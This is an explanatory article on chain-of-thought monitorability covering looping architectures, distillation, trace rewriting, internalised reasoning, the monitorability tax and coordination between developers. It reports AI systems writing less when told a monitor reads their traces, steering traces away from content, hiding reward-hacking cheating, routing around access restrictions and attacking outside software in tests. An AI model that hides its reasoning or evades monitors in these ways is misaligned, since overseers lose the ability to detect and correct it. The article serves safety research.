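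OpenAI's staff have said less about the design. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as mentioned earlier. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness, denied that OpenAI uses "neuralese" models, which reason in vectors instead of words. Tomek Korbak, also at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading company trains a frontier-scale recurrent model would be one of the darkest in the current era of AI, and that this day had not come. Joshua Achiam, another employee, would neither confirm nor deny the report.

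None of these statements confirms looping, and Pachocki's does not rule it out. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could have a depth of up to 200, with either 200 separate layers or 100 layers that run twice. His limit also barely constrains how much Astra and Sol differ in depth. If it covers both models, one could be half as deep as GPT-4 and the other twice as deep, a fourfold difference.

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, thinks people have made too much of looping. His example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice and so behaves roughly like a model with 44. He treats Astra's architecture as a rumour and questions whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought.

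Several safety researchers were alarmed before they knew how deep the model was. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He was mainly concerned that developers would scale up the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors. He had helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, and said the investigation had relied heavily on reading the agents' traces.

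Pachocki's statement reassured some people who had been worried by the report. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report very bad if true, was glad that the increase in opaque serial depth now seemed minor. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he saw a serious risk of a gradual move towards models with many loops.

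### Which causes the data can separate

Korbak attributes the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or direct pressure on the trace. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, lists several factors: models can do more without written reasoning, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and their reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, which developers often have to supervise. That supervision could put indirect pressure on the trace, much as penalties on the answer did in the small models described earlier.

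Models' control over their reasoning traces has increased sharply. Only a year earlier, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gave two reasons why monitoring works, one of which was that models struggle to suppress information even when told to. OpenAI measures control by telling a model how to write its trace, for example without certain words or only in lower case. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote a legible trace about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, with no information about the answer, and then answered correctly.

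OpenAI finds that models' control over their reasoning traces and their ability to solve problems without written reasoning have risen together across several generations, so the two are hard to separate. The link makes sense, since a model that doesn't need its trace to solve a problem can fill the trace with something else. Control also rose during Astra's reinforcement learning. OpenAI had not seen this in previous models and is still investigating why.

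One of OpenAI's tests partly separates a model's need to write out its reasoning from its propensity to do so. Researchers told Astra to carry out a forbidden action and, in some runs, added that a monitor was reading its trace. Astra wrote far less in those runs, although the researchers had not asked it to hide anything, and some successful runs at the highest effort settings contained no written reasoning. The task was the same with and without the warning, so the shorter traces reflect a lower propensity to write rather than less need to. A short trace therefore does not always mean that the task was easy, but the test doesn't show how often the same thing happens in ordinary use, where nobody has ordered the model to misbehave.

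Changes in wording probably played a smaller part. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and had more unclear phrases, but could generally understand it. The institute also had some preliminary evidence that legibility gets worse in later steps of long tasks.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that capability cannot be the whole explanation. It estimates that Astra's general ability would have predicted a maths horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, rather than the actual 30.9. The estimate comes from a trend read off a graph, and contaminated test problems could account for some of the difference. The commentary also points out that monitorability fell most where the model might have something to hide. But tests of misconduct often rely on a remark that the model does not need to write, so monitorability would also fall first on these tests if the model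 simply wrote less.

The published data do not show whether architecture contributed. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the increase in control, but it has not published a comparison of two versions of Astra that differ only in how many times their layers run. It could more easily test the role of capability by sorting the test questions by whether each model can answer them without written reasoning. If Astra's traces were as informative as Sol's on questions that neither model could answer without it, greater capability would explain most of the fall.

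### Fewer signs of misbehaviour

OpenAI argues that Astra is better aligned than Sol, which would make weaker monitoring less dangerous. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. However, the monitor relied partly on the trace, so it could have missed more of Astra's violations. Even if both models misbehaved equally often, a monitor slightly less than half as likely to detect Astra's violations would produce the same figures. Serious violations usually show up in actions as well, so weaker detection probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

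Astra also did better than Sol on tests that depend less on the trace. In simulated office work, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. When a warning or an access restriction blocked a task, Astra looked for a way round it 19% of the time, compared with 64% for Sol.

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, and Astra often mentions that it might be in a test. Apollo Research found such mentions in 41.1% of samples at one of the higher effort settings, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

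The UK AI Security Institute's results were less favourable. In simulated hacking challenges whose rules did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its trace whether the environment was simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how far this influenced its actions. The traces were still informative in these long tasks, because in a subset of runs the institute examined, Astra always considered in writing what the rules allowed, then often broke them.

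## What distillation does to reasoning traces

A model can also pick up its way of reasoning from another model. In the usual form of distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's traces and answers. For a question x, a trace z and an answer y, training reduces

loss = −log P(z, y | x)

where P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's text. The loss adds up over tokens and treats them all alike, so the student learns to use an odd word about as often as the teacher does, whether or not the word helps.

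Student models pick up patterns of reasoning as well as vocabulary. *ReJump* reports that distilled models explore, check and overthink more than the models they started from. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) studies "thought anchors", sentences in a trace that receive unusual attention from later sentences and seem to steer the reasoning. It trained a small Llama model on the traces of a distilled R1 model and compared which sentences the two models attended to in 128 of those traces. Their attention patterns were more similar after the training.

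### Wording that passes between generations

Developers sometimes train a new model on its predecessors' reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The new model then starts with any changes in wording that arose during its predecessors' reinforcement learning.

Suppose 2% of traces contain a strange word, and reinforcement learning doubles that share in each generation. After three generations the share is 16%, although no single round of training changed the wording much. If the developer removes 90% of the affected traces between generations, the share after the third generation is under 0.2%.

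OpenAI's later models may have inherited o3's odd words, but this is unconfirmed. The models may instead have been alike from the start because they share a pretrained model. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes a method that could help to settle the question. For each sentence a student model writes, the method compares the probability the teacher assigns to it with the probability the student assigned to it before distillation. If o3 assigns a high probability to a sentence about "illusions" and the original pretrained model does not, inheritance is the better explanation. Only OpenAI could run this test, and it would have to use a copy of the student from before reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning might have produced the same word independently.

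### Cleaning traces before training on them

As a precaution, developers can filter traces for legibility before a new model learns from them, as DeepSeek-AI did for R1. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has proposed a specific version of this. Filtering may leave too little data if nearly every trace contains something odd, and developers may worry about losing performance. A filter would also probably miss ordinary words that have changed their meaning, as "scoreboard" did in o3's traces.

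A developer can instead have another model rewrite the traces. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* tests this on 10,000 correct maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased the traces, and the researchers trained Claude 3.7's pretrained base model on either the originals or the paraphrases. The two resulting models scored about the same on a standard maths test. Paraphrasing the traces in separate chunks, which made their style less consistent, gave worse results, especially in smaller models.

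The experiment tested whether the original traces contained hidden information, but the result also suggests that traces can be rewritten without much reducing what a smaller model learns from them. The smaller model learned much less when 20% of the words were deleted at random. A developer might therefore improve performance by cleaning up garbled traces, although random deletions are not the same as drifted wording.

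Anthropic's published examples show that paraphrasing reasoning traces can distort their meaning. Where the original model wrote that it wanted to double-check a calculation, the paraphraser often wrote "This is wrong", and the student learned to use the phrase. In one trace, the student correctly worked out the sine and cosine of 330°, then wrote "This is wrong. Let's try something different." The sentences are legible, but a monitor that took them literally would conclude that the calculation was wrong.

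Shortening traces seems to reduce student models' accuracy more than rewording them does. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained students on R1's traces, on summaries of them, or on short traces that a program had built from the correct steps. They also asked 100 people, each of whom saw only one type of trace, to rate how easy the traces were to follow and trust. On a five-point scale, R1's traces averaged about 3.4, the summaries 4.5 and the program's traces 4.8. Yet R1's traces produced the most accurate students in all but one of the models tested, and the program's traces the least accurate. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, the main paraphrases had to stay within 25% of the original length.

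The style of the rewrite also affects how well the student learns. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that training small models on a stronger model's polished solutions can leave them worse at maths than training them on their own solutions. In *Shape of Thought*, a model learned more from human solutions after paraphrasing them into something closer to its own style. Keeping a model's own legible traces may therefore hurt the student's performance less than replacing them with another model's prose. But this advantage would shrink if the model's style had drifted, because the next student starts from a pretrained model, which is more familiar with ordinary English than with the drifted style.

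### Copying the form of reasoning

A student can imitate how its teacher's reasoning looks without using it in the same way. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares the length of models' traces with the time people need for the same problems. Teachers trained by reinforcement learning generally wrote more on problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. Distilled students also wrote at length, but this correlation largely disappeared. *Cognitive Flow* (Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2025) sorts the steps of R1's traces into types, such as calculation and conclusion, and examines which types follow which. R1's distilled versions had similar patterns in some conditions but differed from R1 on simpler problems.

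At worst, a small student model that copies these habits never reaches an answer. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes this happening in models that kept repeating themselves and reconsidering their work.

Bhambri and colleagues tested whether the content of the copied steps mattered. They trained two small models on questions with correct answers, adding either correct traces, traces with the wrong category and wrong facts, or no traces. The table shows how often the models then answered new questions correctly.

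| Student and task | No traces | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, questions about overlapping dates | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama, questions about overlapping dates | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen, web search questions | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama, web search questions | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen, short logic stories | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama, short logic stories | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

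Training student models on wrong traces often did little harm, and on questions about dates it worked better than training on correct ones. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the students learned the structure of the traces rather than their meaning. An overseer reading such a student's trace would see a confident explanation that had little to do with the answer.

However, in every row but one, students that had never seen a trace did about as well as those trained on correct traces, or better. They could apparently answer without one, so the content of the traces had little chance to affect the scores. The exception was Qwen on web search questions, where students trained on correct traces scored six points higher than those trained on wrong ones, though even wrong traces helped a great deal. The experiment therefore shows that a student can learn decorative reasoning for tasks that don't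 require reasoning, but it doesn't show that a student would do the same on a long proof.

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, also found that students could do about as well when some of the patterns they copied led to wrong answers. But *Shape of Thought* points out that a trace that ends in a wrong answer often contains many sound steps. A student that learns from such a trace may be learning more than style.

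### Does the student rely on its trace?

Some evidence suggests that distilled models depend on their traces more than other models do. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) reports that their confidence systematically increased as they reasoned, unlike that of the other types of model in the study. The paper suggests that this may be because R1's traces teach widely useful procedures, and because these students had no later training to make their reasoning please people. It also suggests that a teacher may already have the answer when it writes out a justification, while a smaller student has to work through the justification to reach the answer.

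Rising confidence suggests that the trace has some influence on the answer, but the trace may still omit other influences, such as a hint.

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) looks for the copied habits inside a distilled model. Removing internal features linked to self-reflection and other kinds of reasoning made the distilled model much less likely to write words associated with them, such as "wait", but hardly changed the original model. Strengthening one of these features made the distilled model reason at great length about 5 − 1. The features therefore control how the distilled model reasons in writing, but these results do not show that writing "wait" improves the answer.

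### Moving written steps into the weights

Distillation can also remove the trace. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, call their method stepwise internalisation. They first train a model to write every step, then delete the steps from the training text a little at a time, starting from the beginning. If the full trace has m tokens and they have deleted s of them, training reduces

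loss = −log P(answer, tokens s + 1 to m of the trace | question)

To multiply 12 by 34, a model can add 48 and 360 to get 408. Deng and colleagues write numbers backwards, which makes them easier for the model to predict.

| Trace tokens deleted | Trace the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | nothing | 8 0 4 |

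At each stage, the model has to do slightly more of the reasoning in its vectors. Coconut's training follows a similar schedule but replaces the missing text with continuous vectors, whereas here nothing replaces it.

The method trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. It answered 11 times as fast as a version that wrote out the steps, which took 246 tokens. The model still needed written steps during training. When trained only on questions and answers, it got none of the nine-digit problems right and only 29% of the four-digit ones.

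This is consistent with the argument that depth limits unwritten reasoning, because many of the 246 tokens record calculations that don't depend on one another, such as multiplying the first number by different digits of the second. A model can do these in parallel. Deng and colleagues suspect that the early steps are the easiest to internalise because the model can spread them across the positions of the question. Deleting steps from the end of the trace rather than the start worked much worse.

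Results on grade-school maths were more modest.

| Model | Writes its steps | Internalised steps | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 35% | 17% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 31% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% |

Internalising the steps always beat training on answers alone, but barely so for Phi-3. Every model did better when it could write.

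Training is also slow and fragile. In the multiplication experiments, Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens per pass through the training data, so removing 246 took about 31 passes. Deleting 16 at a time made training fail. At eight per pass, a 5,000-token trace would need 625 passes. They also had to reset part of the training algorithm after each deletion and occasionally delete extra tokens ahead of schedule to make the change between stages less abrupt. Even then, one of two otherwise identical runs on nine-digit numbers could fail by chance.

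A developer could train a model to internalise only some of its reasoning steps. On 11-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small could not internalise every step, but a version that had internalised some of them was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as one that wrote them all. This may be worse for a monitor than it seems, because the remaining trace is correct but lacks the first steps, which could be the plan in a model that plans before it acts.

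Later work takes up the idea in other forms. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* trains a model on its own cut-off reasoning, and *Learning through Internalization* (2026) asks which tasks are easy or hard to internalise. This matters for oversight because a monitor would first lose access to the reasoning on tasks that are easy to internalise. Deng and colleagues suggest training a model to work both with and without written steps, so that users can choose between speed and an explanation. An overseer would still have to assume that such a model could do the task without writing out the steps.

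### Hiding traces from competitors

Because traces are good training data, a company that shows them risks helping competitors copy its model. According to *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), many closed models do not reveal their original traces. Users may get only the answer, or a summary written by another model. Bhambri and colleagues' results suggest that summaries can help readers while making the model harder to copy, since people found them easier to follow than the original traces but most student models learned less from them.

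Hiding traces offers limited protection against distillation, however, because researchers can generate reasoning that fits a visible answer and train a student on it. *TraceForge* (2026) cites earlier work in which students trained this way did better than students trained on answers alone, and sometimes better than students trained on the original traces. The generated reasoning need not match how the teacher reached its answer. A student trained on it learns to give reasons made up afterwards, which might make its own traces less faithful.

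A developer can still read traces that are hidden from users. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI's monitors generally have access to everything the model produces, including its traces, tool calls and answers. But a company that builds an agent on someone else's model may be able to monitor only the agent's actions, which is much less effective. Outside investigators also depend on the developer for the traces.

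### Altering traces to spoil them as training data

Some researchers try to leave a trace visible but make it less useful for training a student model. The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* disrupts the thought anchors, on the theory that a student then fails to learn which steps matter. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compares ordinary traces with those produced under several such defences. One defence usually kept the full logic of a solution but removed most of the hesitation, backtracking and repetition. It also sometimes led the model to solve a problem differently. When asked for one value of an unknown function, the unprotected model first derived a general formula, while the protected one substituted numbers directly into the given equation.

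This defence, like a length penalty, could remove what a monitor is meant to detect, even though a reader might prefer the cleaner trace. Whether the developer's own monitor loses that information depends on when the trace is altered.

| Method | What outside users can read | What the developer's monitor can read |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the trace | Answer only | Full trace |
| Show a summary | Summary | Full trace |
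| Alter a copy after the model finishes | Altered copy | Original trace |
| Alter the wording as the model writes | Altered trace | The same altered trace |
| Internalise all the steps | Answer only | Answer only |

If the defence changes the model's choice of words as it writes, the model reasons with the altered trace, so the developer has no cleaner original to keep. A developer that wants to protect its model without weakening its own monitoring should therefore hide the trace or alter a separate copy.

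### Can distillation make traces readable again?

A student model copies the style of its training data, so training it on readable traces should make its own traces readable. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares a distilled model with one that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The distilled model's traces looked more like human problem-solving, with trial and error and frequent expressions of doubt. In Sullivan and Koller's terms, imitation also limits how far a model can drift from its examples, while outcome-based reward does not.

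In Jose's study, R1's distilled versions produced more legible traces than R1 itself. They averaged about 3.3, compared with 4.30 for R1 and 4.59 for R1-Zero, on a scale where higher scores mean less legible traces. DeepSeek-AI trained the distilled models on filtered traces and gave them no reinforcement learning of their own, so distillation may have made R1's writing more legible.

But when nostalgebraist reran R1 on another host, it averaged 2.3, which is better than the distilled models' original score. The apparent improvement from distillation may therefore have come from a faulty copy of R1. The new score doesn't reliably show that distillation makes traces harder to read either, because nostalgebraist did not rerun the distilled models. They are also smaller and less capable than R1, and a trace can be hard to follow because the reasoning is confused, even if the wording is clear.

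A fairer test would run these models on the same reliable host and compare them on questions they can all answer. A developer could isolate the effect of filtering by training copies of one pretrained model on filtered and unfiltered traces, then putting both through the same reinforcement learning. If the traces from the filtered copy became just as hard to read by the end, the developer would have to filter traces again for every generation of models.

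## How much capability developers would give up for readable reasoning

Developers usually have to give something up to keep traces readable. A developer that filters inherited traces has less data to train on. One that drops a length penalty pays for more tokens, and one that rules out looping forgoes any capability looping would have added. In 2025, Baker and colleagues called this sacrifice a monitorability tax and expected developers to accept slightly weaker models or more expensive inference. The name resembles "alignment tax", an older term for the performance a model loses when its developer trains it to behave well.

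### Two ways to measure the tax

A developer can measure the tradeoff for readable reasoning as the extra compute a readable model needs to match a less readable one, or as the gap in capability between the two when they use the same compute.

The figures in this example are invented. The small model has a fifth as many parameters as the large one, and compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

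| Option | Tokens written | Compute | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 1,000 | 1 | 60% |
| Small model, high effort | 15,000 | 3 | 60% |
| Large model, higher effort | 3,000 | 3 | 64% |

Suppose the small model is the easiest to monitor. It needs three times as much compute as the large model at low effort to reach the same capability, and it scores four percentage points lower than the large model at higher effort with the same compute. A company with idle hardware can use the extra compute and lose no capability. If all its chips are busy, the four points are the better measure, because the company could have gained them by running the large model at higher effort on the same compute.

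OpenAI uses the term in both senses in its 2025 summary of Guan and colleagues' research. The company trained a family of models of increasing size, the largest with about a hundred times the pretraining compute of the smallest. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran each model at several effort settings and compared monitorability between models that scored equally on capability tests.

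It wasn't obvious in advance whether larger or smaller models would be easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can leave more out of its trace. A smaller one has to write more down but may use its trace less effectively.

OpenAI found that a developer could replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at higher effort and get about the same capability from a model that is easier to monitor, though this takes more compute. Using that compute for longer reasoning from the large model instead would add a little capability but make the model much harder to monitor.

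This is the most direct measurement of the tax so far, but it comes from one training run per model. The medium-sized model's results differed noticeably from the pattern in the others, which could be chance. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the tradeoff might differ on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also left out waiting time. In the invented example, the small model writes 15 times as many tokens as the large one at low effort. Even if it wrote each token three times as fast, the user would wait five times as long.

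Swapping a large model for a smaller one works only when the large model is running below full effort. A developer that needs its largest model at the highest effort setting would have to give up capability, because a smaller model can't match it. The developer would also gain less from the swap, since traces at high effort are already long and fairly easy to monitor.

A developer could limit what it gives up by requiring readable reasoning only where misbehaviour would do the most damage, such as in agents that can change the developer's own training code. If a tenth of requests needed three times the compute and the rest stayed the same, total compute would rise by 20%. It is harder to use a readable architecture for only some requests, because offering both a readable and an unreadable design would mean training two models.

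### The price of leaving the trace out of training

Baker and colleagues propose leaving the trace out of the reward, but a developer that never trains against a monitor also gives up the improvement their model made before it learned to hide its cheating. Hidden cheating became much more common about a quarter of the way through training. Baker and colleagues could see this because they had built tasks in which a program could detect cheating. Without such a check, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training against the monitor.

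A monitor that isn't used in training can still reject suspicious attempts when the model is in use. Baker and colleagues let the model try each task until an attempt passed the monitor, up to 32 times. The extra computation this requires depends on how often the model misbehaves. If the monitor rejects half of all attempts, the model needs two on average. If it rejects 97%, the model needs about 33 on average, and all 32 allowed attempts will fail 38% of the time. Midway through training, a model that had not been trained against the monitor cheated so much that it often ran out of attempts.

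### An earlier measurement

OpenAI researchers had measured a related trade-off between accuracy and legibility before reasoning models came into use. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible, despite a small penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

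To keep the solutions easy to check, they added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The main model, the prover, played two roles. In the helpful role it tried to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role it tried to write incorrect solutions that also convinced it. The verifier then trained on solutions from both roles, and the process repeated.

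In the version that worked best, the reward depends on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that problem.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, v above 0 | +v | −v |
| Wrong, v above 0 | −v | +v |
| Any solution with v at or below 0 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful solution with a v of 2 earns 2 if it is correct and loses 2 if it is wrong. An unconvincing solution always loses 1, so the prover has to write clearly even when its answer is right.

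By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge the original model's, and the prover was substantially more accurate than at the start. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax, a term from a 2022 essay by Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors.

A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute worked well, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that better training settings might have fixed this.

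They also think their estimate of the tax may be too high, because the model had to use the same text to find the answer and to convince the verifier. Instead, one model could reason in any form, and a second could turn the result into a clear solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops this idea. It keeps the model that solves the problem fixed and trains a translator that must give the same answer in a form that a verifier can check. The translator can't make the answers less accurate, so the remaining drawback is the compute needed to train and run it.

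This would solve the problem of checking answers but not the problem of monitoring. A proof that a program works can be sound even if the model that wrote the program was also looking for a way to disable its monitor. Kirchner and colleagues say that their definition of legibility ignores how the prover reasoned. A monitor looking for bad intentions needs the original trace, and a developer with a good translator might feel less need to keep that trace readable.

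### When readability costs almost nothing

Developers can sometimes make reasoning readable while giving up almost no capability. DiffusionGemma scored no worse when Engels and colleagues limited the vectors it carries between drafts to a few probable tokens. Stricter limits tended to lower its scores, so the loss depends on how much of the vector a developer wants to be able to read.

DiffusionGemma's design favours this result, because the model builds its vectors from the embeddings of ordinary tokens. Engels and colleagues also applied the limit only after training. Keeping it in place throughout training would at least prevent the model from learning to rely on anything the limit excludes, though it might reduce capability more.

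DeepSeek-AI's language-consistency reward, which slightly lowered R1's performance, is another small price, and one that a developer chose to pay in a released model.

### Would unreadable reasoning be much more capable?

These measured losses in capability are small, but many people expect developers to abandon readable traces anyway. Their argument depends on three claims all being true: unreadable reasoning will turn out to be much more capable, competitors will then adopt it, and no rule or agreement will stop them.

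*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives reasons for and against the first claim. One is that vectors can carry far more information than words. The post suggests, paraphrasing the researcher Eric Drexler, that it would be strange if the best language for a machine consisted of tokens for "mouth noises".

One reply is that natural language is a strong local optimum, meaning that small departures from it make reasoning worse even if some distant alternative would be better. Nearly everything a model learned in pretraining is tied to the ordinary use of words, so a model that starts using a word in a new way loses some of that knowledge. Garbled text also uses up tokens without adding anything. Language is also flexible enough that people have used it for almost every kind of reasoning.

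This is a better argument against drift than against a new architecture. Reinforcement learning changes a model in small steps, so the model can stay at a local optimum for a long time. A developer that decides to feed vectors back into the lower layers can skip the worse alternatives in between. The choice then depends on how much capability the new design adds, and so far the gains in comparable models have been a few percentage points at most. Nobody has published a test of a large model that learned to reason in vectors through long reinforcement learning, so a much larger gain remains possible.

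The post also points out that slow pretraining matters less as companies spend more on later training. It was a serious handicap for models that pass vectors forward when, by the post's estimate, companies spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on later training, but spending on later training has since grown enormously. Suppose the new design triples the cost of pretraining and leaves the rest unchanged. With a ratio of 100 to 1, the whole run costs almost three times as much. If the two stages would otherwise cost the same, it costs twice as much. That is still a large increase, and vectors also complicate reinforcement learning.

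### How far behind would a developer fall?

Whether a loss of capability is bearable depends on how quickly models are improving. If the length of task that models can complete doubles at a steady rate, a developer can convert a loss into a delay:

lag = doubling time × log₂(1 / (1 − loss))

If this time horizon doubles every four months and readable reasoning shortens it by 20%, the lag is 4 × log₂(1.25), or about 1.3 months. The table gives the lag for other losses and for slower progress.

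| Loss of time horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 13.3 | 23.3 |

A company could probably survive being five or six weeks behind, though customers who always want the best model might leave. Being more than a year behind would be much more serious. The argument that competition would push developers to give up readable reasoning therefore holds only if unreadable reasoning is better by a large factor, rather than by a few percentage points.

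The calculation assumes that the loss stays the same size. If unreadable reasoning also made progress faster, the gap would keep growing. For example, if the competitor's horizon doubled every three months and the readable model's every four, then after a year the competitor's would be 16 times as long as at the start and the readable model's 8 times, a lag of four months. After two years the lag would be eight months. The gap could grow this way if companies rely on their own models for research, because a weaker model would then slow down work on its successor.

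The lag could also understate how much a higher cost per request matters, because users might not notice that a model is six weeks behind but will notice if it costs three times as much.

### What readable traces are worth to the developer

The second claim, that competitors will adopt unreadable reasoning, is plausible if the gain is large. In the discussion under *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, one participant predicted that every AI company would use it if it made models meaningfully better. Another agreed but thought it still worth asking whether and when that would happen.

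When the gain from less readable reasoning is smaller, a developer has to weigh it against the loss of readable traces, which help it find mistakes in its training. Baker and colleagues ran their monitor while a frontier model was training, so the team could fix problems as they came up. The monitor flagged one widespread trick, in which the model raised an error that skipped the tests, before any of the staff noticed it. It also caught the model copying reference solutions that someone had forgotten to remove from the task files. A model that earns rewards in these ways learns less about programming, so finding the problem improves the product as well as its safety.

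Korbak and colleagues describe similar benefits for testing. Traces can show that a model has memorised an answer, or that it failed because of a bug in the test software. Without them, a company could misjudge which of two models is better.

Traces can also help prevent expensive accidents. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running.

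These benefits make up for some of the lost capability, though possibly not all of it. A company gets most of the debugging value from traces that reveal common mistakes, so it might accept a model whose traces omit rare but serious misbehaviour. It could also keep a model with readable reasoning for research and sell one without it, although bugs in the second model's training would then be harder to find. The company would also bear the whole loss from selling a weaker model, while much of the harm from undetected misbehaviour would fall on other people.

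### Would developers pay if others did?

Davies and Bearman describe giving up capability for readable reasoning as a coordination problem. Most leading developers seem to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to give up capability for it without some assurance that its competitors will do the same. Davies and Bearman want companies to publish regular measurements, which could provide this assurance.

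Whether that would work depends on the developers' incentives. Suppose each of two developers rates the outcome at 4 if both keep readable traces, 2 if neither does, and 0 if it keeps them but its competitor doesn't.

Suppose two developers each get 4 if both keep readable traces. If a developer that drops them alone gets 3, each will keep them as long as it believes the other will. Published measurements could then be enough, because the developers only need to trust each other. But if dropping them alone is worth 5, each developer does better by dropping them whatever the other does, and measurements would only show that both had dropped them. Changing that outcome would require making it more costly to drop them, for example through a fine or the loss of customers.

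Whether disclosure is enough depends largely on how much capability companies gain from unreadable reasoning. It may well be enough while the gain is only a few extra points, but companies would probably need an enforceable rule if unreadable reasoning offered a year's lead.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces had become harder to monitor. The report attracted a lot of criticism, and US senator Chris Van Hollen pressed the company's chief executive about the model, but OpenAI released it anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough by itself. The criticism was also possible only because OpenAI published the results. If honest reports lead only to criticism, companies may start to publish less.

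The discussion of the coordination problem covers only American companies. Developers elsewhere could still compete without readable traces, though American companies' lead might be large enough that they could keep their traces readable and stay ahead.

### Could anyone check an agreement?

The claim that no rule or agreement will stop developers is the hardest of the three to test, because nobody has tried a binding one. Davies and Bearman describe current disclosures about monitorability as voluntary. A useful rule would at least need to be checkable.

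Ordinary customers often can't see the traces. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, compares what companies make available. Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw reasoning, while OpenAI supplies only summaries for its recent reasoning models. Google shows the full reasoning in its online console but sends only an encoded signature to software that uses the model. Hiding traces makes a model harder to copy and keeps any dangerous information in them from users.

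Checking would therefore fall to outsiders with special access, for which there is some precedent. Davies and Bearman report that developers shared internal models and their raw traces with METR for a trial assessment of frontier risks. Google DeepMind has said it may give evaluators raw traces when this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share details of a model's architecture when they are highly relevant to assessing risk, but warned that such information could easily leak. Under both statements, the company would decide whether to share.

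A limit on architecture would be easier to check than a standard for wording, because an inspector who knows a model's design can calculate its opaque serial depth without judging any text. Inspectors might disagree about whether a trace is clear, and a clear trace can still be incomplete. But a limit on depth would not have settled the dispute over Astra. OpenAI puts Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, even though Astra's traces are harder to monitor.

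Davies and Bearman recommend five kinds of disclosure, chosen from 21 candidates. They compared them with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026.

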